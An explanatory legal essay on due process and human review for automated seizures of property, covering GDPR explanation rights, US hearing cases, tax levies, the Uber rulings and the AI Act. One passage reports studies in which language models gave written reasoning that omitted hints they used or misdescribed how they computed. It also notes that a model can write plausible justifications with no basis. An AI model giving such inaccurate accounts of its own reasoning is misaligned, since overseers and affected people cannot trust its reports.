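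The Court of Justice held that the GDPR's right of access, in Article 15, gives a person subject to an Article 22 decision a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. It derived this from the purpose of Article 22's safeguards, because people cannot effectively contest a decision they do not understand. The explanation must be concise and intelligible. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because an ordinary person could not tell from it what counted against her. The Court suggested that a national court might accept an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result. For CK, that might mean learning whether she would have got the phone with a different address.

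Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it actually reached the assessment that led to CK being refused the contract, including why it differed from the one she was shown. The judgment does not entitle her to the expert's full list, which contains other people's data. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that excluded access as a matter of course whenever a business secret was at stake.

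This gives an owner a good argument against a bank or credit agency that says its reasons are confidential. It does not enable her to check the explanation, and she may have to leave that to a regulator or judge. She has to ask for the explanation, and the right covers only human beings and only decisions that are fully automated. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to explanation for some decisions in which people also take part.

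### Two letters to Marta

Suppose the tax office sends Marta this letter:

> Our automated system found that you owe €3,000 in tax, including interest. You did not respond to our earlier notices, so we have collected the amount from your bank account under our statutory powers. The system compares names, dates of birth, addresses and tax records to make sure it identifies the right person.

Everything in the letter could match the office's records, and it lists the types of data involved. But Marta cannot tell from it which item was wrong, and its sentence about earlier notices suggests she ignored them. If she objects, a reviewer will find the same debt under the same name and may conclude she is stalling.

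A useful letter would look more like this:

> We took €3,000 from your account on 4 March for income tax for 2023. The debt belongs to a taxpayer whose number ends in 417. Our program linked your account to that number because the names are the same and the dates of birth differ by one digit. It did not compare tax numbers. We sent our earlier notices to an address in Harbour Street. If you are a different person, send us a copy of your identity card and your tax number.

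Marta can disprove three statements in this letter with papers she has at home. The official who reads it can also see that the program skipped the most reliable check. The office may hesitate to disclose details about the other taxpayer, but it can identify the mismatch without printing his or her full number or date of birth. Anything more sensitive can go to a court or regulator, as in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

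An office that relied on the German exception for mass decisions might well consider the first letter sufficient, since an ordinary debtor would need no more. If Marta asked for an explanation, the letter would not meet the Court of Justice's standard, because it does not show how the program connected her data to the debt. But because she has to ask first, the answer could take months.

### Reasons written after the decision

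Authorities often write or improve their reasons only when somebody objects. German law allows an authority to supply missing reasons until the end of the court proceedings on the facts, and a person who missed the deadline to object because reasons were absent is not considered at fault. American courts are stricter. Since the Supreme Court's 1943 *Chenery* decision, they have judged an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave when it acted. In 2019 the Supreme Court sent back a decision to add a citizenship question to the census because the official explanation appeared contrived.

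The German approach makes some sense when the debt is real, because if a levy were cancelled over a defective letter, the office would just send a better letter and take the money again. But an office that has already spent the money has an incentive to look for any argument for keeping it, and an owner who has prepared her case against one reason may face another at the hearing.

Automated decisions change this debate because there may be no official whose reasoning can be reported. The nearest thing to a truthful account is a record of the data the program used and the rule it applied. An explanation based on that record can be accurate even if an official writes it months later. If the office did not keep the record, or has since updated the program, it can only reconstruct how the decision was made.

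Language models make reconstructions easy to produce. An office could give a model the program's log and ask for a clear letter, or give it only the outcome and ask for a justification, and the two letters might read equally well. Given only the outcome, the model would have no information about why the program chose Marta, but it could still write a plausible paragraph about her history of non-payment.

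A language model that makes the decision itself cannot be relied on to explain its reasons accurately either. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave models multiple-choice questions containing hints about the answers and looked for cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25 per cent of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in about 39 per cent. In another Anthropic study that year, researchers traced how a smaller Claude model added 36 and 59. The model worked out an approximate sum and the last digit along separate paths, but when asked, it described the standard method of carrying the one. Newer models may behave differently, and these tests are very different from deciding a tax case. Still, the results give courts a reason not to accept a fluent explanation as proof of how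 a decision was made.

In November 2025 Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, wrote that an immigration agent had asked ChatGPT to write a use-of-force report from a brief sentence and some images. She found that this undermined the agents' credibility and might explain why their reports did not match the video. An appeals court had already paused her injunction as too broad, so her remark is not a rule about machine-written reasons, but it does show that a judge can test them by comparing the text with footage.

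A taxpayer seldom has anything like footage, and may not even know that a machine wrote the letter. In Britain in 2025, Thomas Elsbury, a tax adviser, won a tribunal order requiring HMRC to confirm or deny whether it held information about using generative AI in its checks on research and development tax relief, which HMRC had refused to do. For the owner of a levied account, the program's log would serve the same purpose as the video in Chicago. If the office has to keep the log and produce it on request, she or a court can compare the letter with it line by line. Without the log, even the useful letter to Marta could be made up, and she would have no way of knowing.

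## What hearing is an owner due before or after assets are taken?

Even if the log proves that Marta's money went to pay a stranger's debt, its value to her depends on when someone has to review it. Suppose a junior official checks ten wrongful levies before they go out and stops six. Those six owners can pay their rent on time. A judge who reviews the same ten levies a year later may catch them all and order refunds with interest, but all ten owners will have gone a year without the money. Most owners would still prefer the official's earlier check, even though the judge's decisions are more accurate.

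The US Constitution forbids the government to take property without "due process of law", which usually includes a hearing of some kind, from an exchange of letters to a full trial. American courts have argued for over fifty years about whether the hearing has to come before the property is taken.

### From a stove to a seized car

In *Fuentes v. Shevin* (1972), a U.S. Supreme Court case, Margarita Fuentes had bought a stove and a stereo from Firestone on instalments. After she had been paying for more than a year and owed only about $200, she and Firestone disagreed over repairs to the stove. Firestone filled in the blanks on a form, a court clerk stamped it, and later the same day a deputy sheriff took both appliances from her home. In a companion case from Pennsylvania, a deputy sheriff who knew the forms used them against his former wife to have officers seize their son's clothes, furniture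 and toys.

Florida guaranteed Fuentes a trial eventually, but the Court held by four votes to three that a hearing must come while it can still prevent the loss, because a later refund cannot make up for the time without the property. Florida let people reclaim their goods within three days by posting a bond for double the value, but Fuentes alleged that none of the defendants in 442 such cases in her county in 1969 had done so. The majority held that even a three-day loss mattered, and that a buyer who really had defaulted was still entitled to be heard.

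Justice White, dissenting, thought that wrongful claims of default were too rare to justify a constitutional rule. A shop makes money from sales and payments, so it has little reason to repossess a stove from a customer who is paying. That argument applies poorly to a tax office, because taxpayers cannot choose to deal with a different one.

Justice White's majority opinion for the U.S. Supreme Court in *Mitchell v. W. T. Grant Co* (1974) upheld a Louisiana procedure that let a creditor have goods seized without first notifying the debtor. The creditor had to swear to the facts in an affidavit and post a bond, a judge had to authorise the seizure, and the debtor could immediately ask the court to undo it. The following year the Court struck down a Georgia law that allowed a creditor to freeze a company's bank account with none of these safeguards. Companies therefore have the same constitutional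 claim to a hearing as people do, but they have no claim to one under Article 22 of the GDPR.

Approval by a human judge is not always enough, however. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Connecticut v. Doehr* (1991), a man suing Brian Doehr over a fist fight asked for a $75,000 attachment on Doehr's house, a charge that would secure any damages. His affidavit consisted of five one-sentence paragraphs and his opinion that he would probably win. A judge approved the attachment without hearing from Doehr, who learned of it only after the sheriff had attached the house. Doehr could still live there, but an attachment makes a house harder to sell or borrow against and can put an existing mortgage into default. The Court found that Connecticut had violated due process.

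The Court contrasted the fight with ordinary debts, which a judge can assess more safely from one side's papers because documents can usually prove them. A tax office could use this contrast to defend an automated levy, since unpaid tax is about as well documented as any debt. In a case like Marta's, though, the documents prove that somebody owes the tax. The doubt is about whether she is that person, and the office's papers may contain little evidence on that point.

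Owners can't use a right to a hearing if they don't know about it. Gary Jones no longer lived in the house he owned in Little Rock, Arkansas. His mortgage company had paid the property tax, but after he paid off the mortgage, the tax went unpaid. The state sent him two certified letters, which both came back unclaimed, and sold the house for about $21,000, roughly a quarter of its value. In *Jones v. Flowers* (2006), the Supreme Court held that a state that learns its letter did not arrive must take further reasonable steps to notify the owner before selling, if any are practicable. The Court suggested sending a letter by regular mail or posting a notice on the door.

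The duty applies only if the state knows that its letter did not reach the owner. A program can record returned mail and stop a sale, so automation could make the duty easier to meet. The duty would not help Marta, because the letters to Harbour Street reached the real debtor and none were returned.

The most recent case in the line is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Culley v. Marshall* (2024). Halima Culley lent her car to her son, and Alabama police seized it after arresting him. Alabama lets innocent owners recover their property at the forfeiture hearing, where a court decides whether the state may keep it for good. According to a summary by the law firm Dorsey, Culley and another owner in the same position waited more than a year. They asked for a quick preliminary hearing on whether the police could hold the cars in the meantime. The Court ruled six to three that the Constitution requires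 a timely forfeiture hearing but no separate hearing before it.

The ABA Journal's *No separate hearing required when police seize cars loaned to drivers accused* explains that the majority relied on history and earlier forfeiture cases. Under one of those cases, from 1983, courts decide whether a forfeiture hearing came too late by weighing the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the owner asked for a hearing, and the harm to her case. That test can identify an unreasonable delay only after the owner has lived through it. The Constitutional Accountability Center, which filed a brief in the case, points out in *Culley v. Marshall* that innocent owners meanwhile have no car to drive to work or medical appointments. Justices Gorsuch and Thomas joined the majority opinion but questioned whether much of modern civil forfeiture is constitutional.

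Under U.S. Supreme Court rulings, the state must ordinarily give notice and a hearing before seizing land or a house, because the owner cannot hide it. The state may seize a car before a hearing if the owner could otherwise move or hide it. Money in a bank is more like a car, because a depositor can empty an account in seconds. But a bank can freeze the money for a few weeks before handing it over. The owner cannot hide it during that time, so there is no need to skip the hearing before the transfer.

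### The price of a hearing

When government itself does the taking, courts usually decide what hearing is due with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. George Eldridge lost his disability benefits after officials concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He could reply in writing beforehand but could get an oral hearing only afterwards, and the wait for a final decision was more than a year. The Court found this sufficient, after considering three factors:

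1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedures will wrongly deprive someone of that interest, and the probable value of additional or substitute safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that the safeguards would cost.

The Court added that the benefit of a further safeguard may at some point be outweighed by its cost, and that the cost may come out of the pockets of deserving claimants. It also said that cost alone does not settle the question. Many lawyers nevertheless read the test as a cost-benefit calculation, under which a safeguard is due if

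> reduction in the error rate × harm done by an error > cost of the safeguard.

Suppose that having an official check a levy before it goes out costs $40, and that a wrong levy does $6,000 of harm, including bounced payments, fees and lost time. If the check cuts wrong levies from 2% to 1%, it prevents one error in every hundred cases and saves an average of $60 a case, so it passes a cost-benefit test. If better software has already brought the error rate down to 0.5% and the check cuts it to 0.25%, the saving is only $15 a case and the check fails. At that error rate, no $40 check could pass, because even one that caught every error would save only $30 a case.

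The break-even point is a reduction in the error rate of two-thirds of a percentage point ($40 divided by $6,000). Once a program's error rate is below that, this reading of the test doesn't support having people check individual decisions, however good the reviewers are. Accurate automation therefore weakens the case for hearings even if nobody sets out to abolish them.

The total number of wrong levies may rise at the same time. An office that sends out 100,000 levies with a 2% error rate wrongs 2,000 people. If automation lets it send out a million with a 0.5% error rate, it wrongs 5,000. By this calculation, the second program is better because each levy is less likely to be wrong, so the larger group of wronged people loses the check.

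The answer also depends on how the office measures errors. In Eldridge's case, the parties put the share of decisions reversed anywhere from 3.3% to 58.6%, according to FindLaw's text of the opinion. The high figure counted only cases appealed at one stage, and the low one was an overall rate. The Court gave neither much weight, partly because claimants could submit new evidence on appeal. An office running a levy program will have the low kind of figure, which counts every decision that was not appealed as correct. If some people were wrongly levied and gave up, the program looks more accurate than it is, and the case for a human check can fail because the figure leaves out errors that the check would have exposed.

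A second problem with relying on averages is that most people may lose a few hundred dollars to a wrong levy while someone else loses her home. In the example, a check that cuts errors from 0.5% to 0.25% would pass if the harm were $20,000 instead of $6,000, since it would then save $50 a case. But the Court judged procedures by how they work for claimants in general. It reasoned that disabled workers usually have other resources, while Justice Brennan's dissent noted that Eldridge had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that his family slept in one bed. An office could check only levies that would take most of an account or that rest on a weak match, so that each check would save much more for the same cost.

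### Hearings that do more than correct errors

Critics of this arithmetic reply that a hearing has value even when it doesn't change the outcome. *Fuentes* supports them, since it held that buyers were entitled to a hearing even if they had defaulted, and that the ordinary costs of a hearing cannot outweigh the right. Jerry Mashaw, an American scholar of administrative law, criticised the *Mathews* test in 1976 for leaving out dignity and equality. In his view, a state that takes a person's savings without letting her speak treats her as an object of administration, even if it takes the correct amount.

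This is a real consideration, but I would be careless to let it carry every case.

A tax commissioner might argue, with some reason, that when the only issue is whether a payment arrived, an official who reads the same screen aloud to the taxpayer does little for her dignity, and other taxpayers bear the cost.

The case for a hearing is stronger where the law leaves something to decide besides the debt. An owner may want to say that she can pay in three months, that the levy will close her shop, or that the office could take the van she doesn't use instead of the one she does. Even a program that is never wrong about the debt can make a bad choice about these things if nobody gives it the facts. Owners who contest levies at hearings also reveal program errors that the office had counted as successes.

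If software compared tax numbers before each levy at a cost of ten cents, the check would pass the *Mathews* cost-benefit test at almost any error rate, and it would have saved Marta. Under that test, a human check has no advantage over an automated one that catches the same errors, so anyone who wants a person in the process has to defend that on other grounds.

### A hearing before the IRS levies

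The Constitution does not guarantee most American taxpayers a hearing before a levy. *Fuentes* listed tax collection among the exceptions to its rule, citing a 1931 case about the government's need to secure its revenue promptly. It explained that the exceptions involved an important public interest, a need for speed, and a government official who had determined that the particular seizure was justified. When a program issues levies from a list, an official may not have made that determination for each one. An owner could argue that the exception does not cover her, but she would be asking a court to narrow a very old rule that favours the government.

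Congress gave American taxpayers a right to a hearing in 1998, when it enacted section 6330 of the Internal Revenue Code. The IRS must give written notice at least 30 days before its first levy for a tax period. If the taxpayer asks for a hearing in time, an appeals officer with no earlier involvement in the case must check that the IRS followed the law. The officer must also weigh the need for efficient collection against the taxpayer's concern that collection be no more intrusive than necessary. The taxpayer can then appeal the decision to the Tax Court.

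Section 6330 also generally bars the IRS from levying for the disputed period while the hearing and any appeal are pending. Someone who misses the 30-day deadline can still ask for an "equivalent" hearing within a year, but it does not stop the levy, and she cannot challenge the result in court. Two people with the same argument can therefore get very different protection depending on whether they meet the deadline.

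An owner has a right to one hearing for each tax period, so one unanswered notice can lead to a long series of automated levies. The IRS may hold the hearing after the levy when it takes a state tax refund, levies on a federal contractor, collects certain employment taxes, or believes delay would put collection at risk.

*Commissioner v. Zuch*, which the Supreme Court decided eight to one in June 2025, exposed a larger gap. Jennifer Zuch contested a levy for her 2010 taxes, arguing that the IRS should have credited her with payments that it had credited to her then-husband. While the case was pending, the IRS kept her refunds from later years and applied them to the disputed debt until it was paid off. The stay on levies did not prevent this, because keeping a refund does not count as a levy. The Court held that the Tax Court could no longer hear the case because there was no levy left to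 contest. Zuch could still seek a refund in another court, but Justice Gorsuch warned in dissent that time limits might bar her claim.

Section 6330 does not protect Marta, because it covers the person who owes the tax. Her remaining option is a claim for wrongful levy, which she generally has to bring within two years. In 2017 Congress extended that period from nine months, which helps people who discover the mistake late, but the remedy still comes after the property is taken.

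### Penalties that no supervisor approves

The 1998 law also added section 6751(b), which bars the IRS from assessing a tax penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed it has personally approved it in writing. Congress was worried that agents were threatening penalties to make taxpayers settle.

The section exempts penalties for filing or paying late, and any other penalty "automatically calculated through electronic means". In 2019 the Tax Court applied the exemption to a couple who had not replied to the notices they were sent. A program had handled their return from selection to penalty notice without an employee's involvement. The result fits Congress's purpose of stopping employees from using penalties to bargain, since no employee was involved. But a supervisor's signature can also stop a mistaken penalty, and the exemption removes that protection in cases no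 employee has looked at.

Treasury regulations that took effect in December 2024 partly settled when a supervisor must approve a penalty proposed by a program. If the taxpayer does nothing, the IRS needs no approval. If she challenges the penalty and an employee considers her answer before the IRS assesses it, a supervisor has to approve it first. The regulations also let supervisors approve later than the Tax Court had been requiring. If the taxpayer can contest a penalty in that court before paying, a supervisor can approve it any time before the IRS issues its formal notice of the tax due. By then an agent may have been using the threat of the penalty for months, which was the practice Congress wanted to end.

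### British powers over bank accounts

Britain's Direct Recovery of Debts scheme puts most of its safeguards before the transfer. The Finance (No. 2) Act 2015 limits the power to debts of at least £1,000 that the taxpayer can no longer appeal, and HMRC must be satisfied that the taxpayer knows she owes the money. In addition to these conditions, HMRC promises a visit. HMRC then tells the bank to hold the money, and the account holder has 30 days to object. If HMRC rejects the objection, she can appeal to the county court, and the money stays in the bank until the process ends.

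An American court applying *Doehr* would probably treat the hold itself as a deprivation, since the owner cannot use her money. In practice the British hold is still better for her, because she gets the visit before the hold and can go to court before the transfer.

HMRC resumed using the power in 2025. The planned instalment scheme for smaller debts still pauses recovery if the debtor objects, which is generous to people who read the notice. However, it no longer guarantees a visit, which also reaches people who do not read notices.

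The Public Authorities (Fraud, Error and Recovery) Act 2025 extends similar powers to other parts of government. The Department for Work and Pensions can order a bank to deduct overpaid benefits from the account of a former claimant whose wages it cannot reach through an employer. The department must first look at bank statements, consider whether the deduction would leave her unable to meet essential living costs, and invite the account holders to respond. She can ask for a review of the order and then appeal to a tribunal, but she cannot dispute the debt itself in that appeal.

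The Act sets a stricter condition for the Cabinet Office, which recovers money lost to fraud against other public bodies. The Cabinet Office may order deductions only if the person accepts the debt or a court or tribunal has finally determined it. This condition is the nearest British equivalent of the hearing in *Fuentes*. It protects people well against claims for debts that do not exist, but less well against mistaken identity, because a program could still send an order for one person's proven debt to another person's bank.

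The same Act lets the benefits department require banks to search for accounts that suggest a claimant is not entitled to a benefit, for example because her savings exceed the limit. Ministers told Parliament that officials would decide what to do about a match. If an official stops a claimant's benefit by mistake, she has a right to challenge the decision but, like Eldridge, goes without the benefit while she waits.

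### The European Convention

Article 1 of Protocol 1 to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the peaceful enjoyment of possessions. The European Court of Human Rights has interpreted it to require that owners have a reasonable opportunity to put their case to the authorities and effectively challenge the interference, although the text mentions no hearing and expressly preserves states' power to enforce taxes. This requirement matters for taxpayers because the Court held in *Ferrazzini v. Italy* (2001) that ordinary tax disputes fall outside the Convention's separate guarantee of a fair trial in civil cases.

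In *Hentrich v. France* (1994), the French tax authorities thought Mrs Hentrich had understated the price of land she had bought, so they used a power to buy it for slightly more than the declared price. The European Court of Human Rights found a violation, partly because she had no proper chance to contest their reasons. But the Court looks at the available procedures as a whole, and a hearing after the taking can be enough.

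The Court has also allowed a state to collect one person's tax from another's property. In *Gasus v. the Netherlands* (1995), a German company had sold a concrete mixer and kept the title until the buyer paid. The Dutch tax collector seized the mixer for the buyer's tax debts. The Court found no violation by six votes to three, partly because the seller had chosen to extend credit and leave the mixer with the buyer. Marta made no such choice, so her case is stronger, although the judgment shows that states have wide discretion in collecting taxes.

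Within these limits, the rules on staying enforcement vary. In Germany an objection to a tax assessment does not stop collection, but the tax office should suspend it on request if there are serious doubts that the assessment is lawful. In a British income tax appeal, the taxpayer can apply to postpone paying the disputed amount. An owner who has to ask for a stay must show early on that something is wrong, so she depends on the reasons she received. An automatic stay protects her before she has identified the mistake.

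In *Janosevic v. Sweden* (2002), the Strasbourg court found that a taxi operator had been denied effective access to a court over tax surcharges, which it treated as criminal penalties. The tax office had taken almost three years to reconsider its decisions, and he was bankrupt before any court had examined them. In *Rousk v. Sweden* (2013), the Strasbourg court found a violation of the right to property where bailiffs had sold a man's home when the debt they could still enforce was only about €800. Marta could rely on such cases if the tax office kept her money for years without an answer or sold her home over a small sum, but they would not oblige it to hear her before the levy.

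## How does the law tell real review from a signature?

A law that relies on human involvement has to distinguish a person who examined the case from one who only signed it off. Under the GDPR, this distinction also determines which other rights an owner has. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, noted in *Better decision-making with AI* (2025) that a decision with meaningful human involvement falls outside Article 22. The owner then loses the safeguards in that article, and with them the right to an explanation that the Court of Justice recognised in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*.

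An organisation can therefore gain a lot by putting an employee's name on each decision. If courts accept a token check as meaningful review, the owner has no real reviewer and no right to ask for one.

### What four legal texts demand

European lawyers usually start from the Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018). The guidelines do not let an organisation avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by fabricating human involvement. If an employee routinely applies computer-generated profiles without influencing the result, the decision is still solely automated. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. In the impact assessment that the GDPR requires for high-risk processing, the organisation should also record how far people are involved in the decision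 and at what stage.

Britain's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 is vaguer because its test depends on "meaningful human involvement", which it does not define. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics or behaviour. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether human involvement in certain kinds of case counts as meaningful. Firms and officials might welcome the clarity, but a government could use the same power to declare its own staff's brief checks meaningful.

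California's privacy regulator has written the most concrete definition of human involvement. Its regulations on automated decision-making technology count a person's involvement only if she knows how to interpret and use the output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A qualified employee who never reads the file fails the test. Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027. The regulations cover decisions about loans and bank accounts but do not bind tax offices, and California's privacy statute exempts much of the data that federal financial privacy law governs.

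Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that develop "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without checking it enough. Article 26 requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

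| What the text asks for | Article 29 Working Party | UK Act of 2025 | California regulations | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competence | Enough to change the decision | Not specified | Knows how to interpret and use the output | Competence and training |
| Information | All relevant data | Not specified | The output and any other relevant information | The system's capacities and limits |
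| Time | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Authority | To change the decision | Not specified | To make or change the decision | To disregard, reverse or stop |
| Automation bias | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Overseers must be able to stay aware of it |
| Records | Degree and stage of human involvement | Not specified | None in the definition | Logs kept for at least six months |

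None of the four texts sets a minimum time for a review, although even a reviewer with full authority and a complete file can do little in a few seconds. Regulators have tried to fill this gap with guidance. The Dutch authority's final guidance of July 2025 calls for manageable workloads and suitable timing, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention* (2025). The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, goes further. Its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) recommends a maximum workload for each shift, no other tasks during review, and independent checks by more than one person for decisions with serious effects, such as a withdrawal of funds. However, the checklist is a self-assessment tool, and a national tax office is free to ignore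 it.

If an official, Jonas, approves 400 proposed levies in an eight-hour day, he has 72 seconds for each. He is trained and may refuse any levy, but his screen shows only a name, a date of birth and an amount. Under the European guidelines his approval should not count as real review, because he cannot consider all the relevant data. The British test is harder to apply, especially because matching a name to a debt may not be profiling, the one factor that the Act tells people to consider. If the office adds tax numbers to the screen but still gives him 72 seconds, his review looks much better. Marta would then have to argue that he could not have considered them in that time, and only the office knows how long he spent.

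An assessor also needs information from outside the program. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), draft guidance from the Dutch Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, gives the example of a misplaced comma that makes an amount look fraudulent, which a person would recognise as a typing error. It also describes an address field left empty because the person's address is protected, which an assessor may need to contact the person to learn. Assessors can also have authority in name only. In the draft's insurance example, a claims handler tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often.

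An office can measure the override rate, the share of reviewed machine decisions that the reviewer changes, but the rate is hard to interpret. If Jonas rejects nothing in a year, he may be rubber-stamping or the program may be very accurate. A high rate is not reassuring either, because according to the EDPS checklist, a system that needs frequent human intervention is badly designed and should not be in use. The checklist also recommends planting simulated errors among the cases and measuring how quickly and accurately operators respond. This gives a clearer answer because the office knows in advance which planted cases Jonas should reject.

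### Uber and Ola in the Amsterdam Court of Appeal

On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, two ride-hailing companies with European offices in the Netherlands.

One case concerned drivers in Britain and Portugal whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Uber replied that software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that a specialist team then investigated and two of its employees had to agree before the company closed an account. In 2021 the district court had accepted this explanation and held that the decisions were not solely automated.

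The appeal court was not persuaded, because Uber had not shown what its employees had done in these cases or what qualifications and knowledge they had. The staff worked in Kraków, and the drivers had no opportunity to give them their side. The court concluded that the human involvement had been little more than symbolic, and that Uber owed the drivers an explanation. Uber argued that explaining would reveal trade secrets, but the court considered it disproportionate to withhold an explanation on that ground when the drivers had lost their work without learning why. In October 2023 the district court found that Uber still had not properly explained two of the deactivations, and set the penalty for non-compliance at €584,000.

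The other two cases were about access to data. The court found that Uber's software made significant automated decisions when it matched drivers with passengers and set fares, and it ordered Ola to explain its use of fraud probability scores and earnings profiles. In 2021 the district court had classed the deductions that Ola's software imposed on drivers as automated decisions made without human involvement. Of these practices, the deductions are the closest to a levy, because the software took money from drivers based on its assessment of them.

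The Uber ruling shows that a procedure requiring two signatures does not prove that either person examined the case, so even an independent double check of the kind the EDPS recommends needs evidence that it happened. The organisation has to supply that evidence, which matters to Marta because she cannot know what Jonas did. The ruling doesn't bind courts outside the Netherlands. It also depended partly on how little evidence Uber gave the judges, so a company that kept notes on each case might win on similar facts.

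### The fine of August 2026

The Dutch authority announced a fine of €824,990,000 on Uber on 21 August 2026. It began with French drivers, more than 170 of whom complained through the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, in 2020. The French data protection authority passed the matter to its Dutch counterpart because Uber's main establishment in the EU is in the Netherlands. In CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the French regulator's statement, the Dutch finding covers two kinds of deactivation:

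- Uber temporarily blocked drivers whom its software suspected of fraud.
- It blocked drivers with low customer ratings, in some cases temporarily and in others permanently.

Sterling's Reuters report, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, describes the kinds of fraud that Uber's software looked for, such as taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them. Someone who knew little about data protection could see why a blocked account was serious.

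 A driver could earn nothing through Uber until the company unblocked the account.

The authority found no human intervention at all in these decisions, according to the CNIL. Software compared driving data and passenger reviews with set thresholds and acted when a driver crossed one. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about how it made the decisions. PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026) reports that the authority dates the conduct to 2018–2022 and accepts that Uber has since stopped it, while DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers' rights* (2026) gives the dates as 2020–2022.

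Uber disputes the decision and the size of the fine. It told Reuters that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not close such accounts permanently without human review, and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. DutchNews reports a narrower claim, that Uber no longer deactivates accounts permanently through automated systems alone, which is compatible with the authority's findings about the past. Uber also said that few drivers were affected and that it deactivated 126 in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure leaves out fraud suspensions and other years.

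Uber has appealed, according to PPC Land, which also cites an analysis that found that close to 40% of the total value of announced GDPR fines has been annulled or is under challenge. The authority found no review, so it did not have to judge the quality of one. If Uber proves that employees did look at some of these cases, the judges will face the harder question from 2023, whether what they did was meaningful.

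The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover in 2025, and the maximum was 4%, so it may well deter other companies. It does much less for the drivers, since it came six years after their complaint and does not replace their lost income. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped them obtain their data, is preparing a collective claim for compensation.

### Which decisions about property the rules reach

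The AI Act's duties on human oversight apply only to high-risk systems, which the Act lists by use. The list includes software that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals but exempts software that detects financial fraud. A bank's model that scores individuals for loans is therefore covered, but a model that scores Marta's bakery company is not. The program that blocks her account on suspicion of fraud is also not covered.

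Tax collection is not on the list. According to Recital 59, systems meant for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The same applies to the administrative work of financial intelligence units, the offices that analyse reports of suspected money laundering. The list does include systems that public authorities use to decide whether to reclaim welfare benefits. An office must therefore arrange human oversight under Article 14 when it uses AI to take back €3,000 in benefits, but not when it uses AI to collect €3,000 in tax.

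No entry in the list mentions land registries or asset freezes. The list may still cover some freezes indirectly, for example if a judge uses AI to apply the law to the facts before ordering one, or if police use a listed tool to evaluate evidence. A simple program such as the one that confused Marta with a debtor may not be an "AI system", because the Act's definition is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people.

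An amending law that entered into force in July postponed the start of the duties for the listed uses from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Even then, Articles 14 and 26 will regulate companies and offices but will not give an owner the right to have a person re-examine her case.

Article 86 gives a more direct right to people whom a decision significantly and adversely affects. If the decision relied on the output of a listed AI system, they can ask the organisation for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, this one still applies when an employee made the final decision. It would help a loan applicant whose bank clerk followed a score, but not Marta, because it has the same gaps as the list. The postponement does not expressly cover Article 86, but the article depends on the high-risk classification,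 so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

The EU's anti-money-laundering regulation (Regulation 2024/1624), which applies from 10 July 2027, will give bank customers a stronger rule. Article 76 lets banks and other regulated firms use automated processes and AI for their checks on customers. But a decision to refuse or end a business relationship, refuse a one-off transaction, or change how closely the firm checks the customer requires meaningful human intervention. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except where it concerns a report of suspicion to the authorities.

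This rule fills part of the gap that Article 22 leaves when a bank acts under a legal duty. It may even help companies, since the paragraph refers to "the customer" without limiting the word to human beings, although a bank could object that the article's title concerns personal data. The rule does not clearly cover a temporary hold on a payment from an existing account. It also does not define "meaningful", so the European guidelines and the Uber ruling will probably influence how banks and courts interpret the word.

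In the Netherlands, the test also affects whether a tax office needs a specific statute to select people for checks by automated profiling. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that the authorities may do this without one, on certain conditions. The central condition, as the Dutch government summarised it, is that any consequences for the person must follow only after meaningful human intervention. A tax office whose reviewers merely sign off would therefore have to ask parliament for a law.

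### Does requiring a human help at all?

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) is probably the first systematic criticism of such rules. Green surveyed 41 policy documents, 23 of them laws or bills, that require or recommend human oversight. He concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably perform the oversight these policies call for. He argues that the policies therefore do harm by making it acceptable for governments to use faulty algorithms and by letting agencies and vendors shift the blame to low-level staff. For example, if Jonas approves a mistaken levy on Marta's account, the office can blame him.

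Green would still allow government algorithms and human oversight, but he proposes that an agency first explain in writing why an algorithm is suitable for the decision, with evidence that any planned human oversight works. This justification then goes to the public for democratic review, and the agency may not use the system until it is approved. Marta's tax office would have had to show, before the first levy, how often its program matched the wrong person and how many wrong matches its officials caught.

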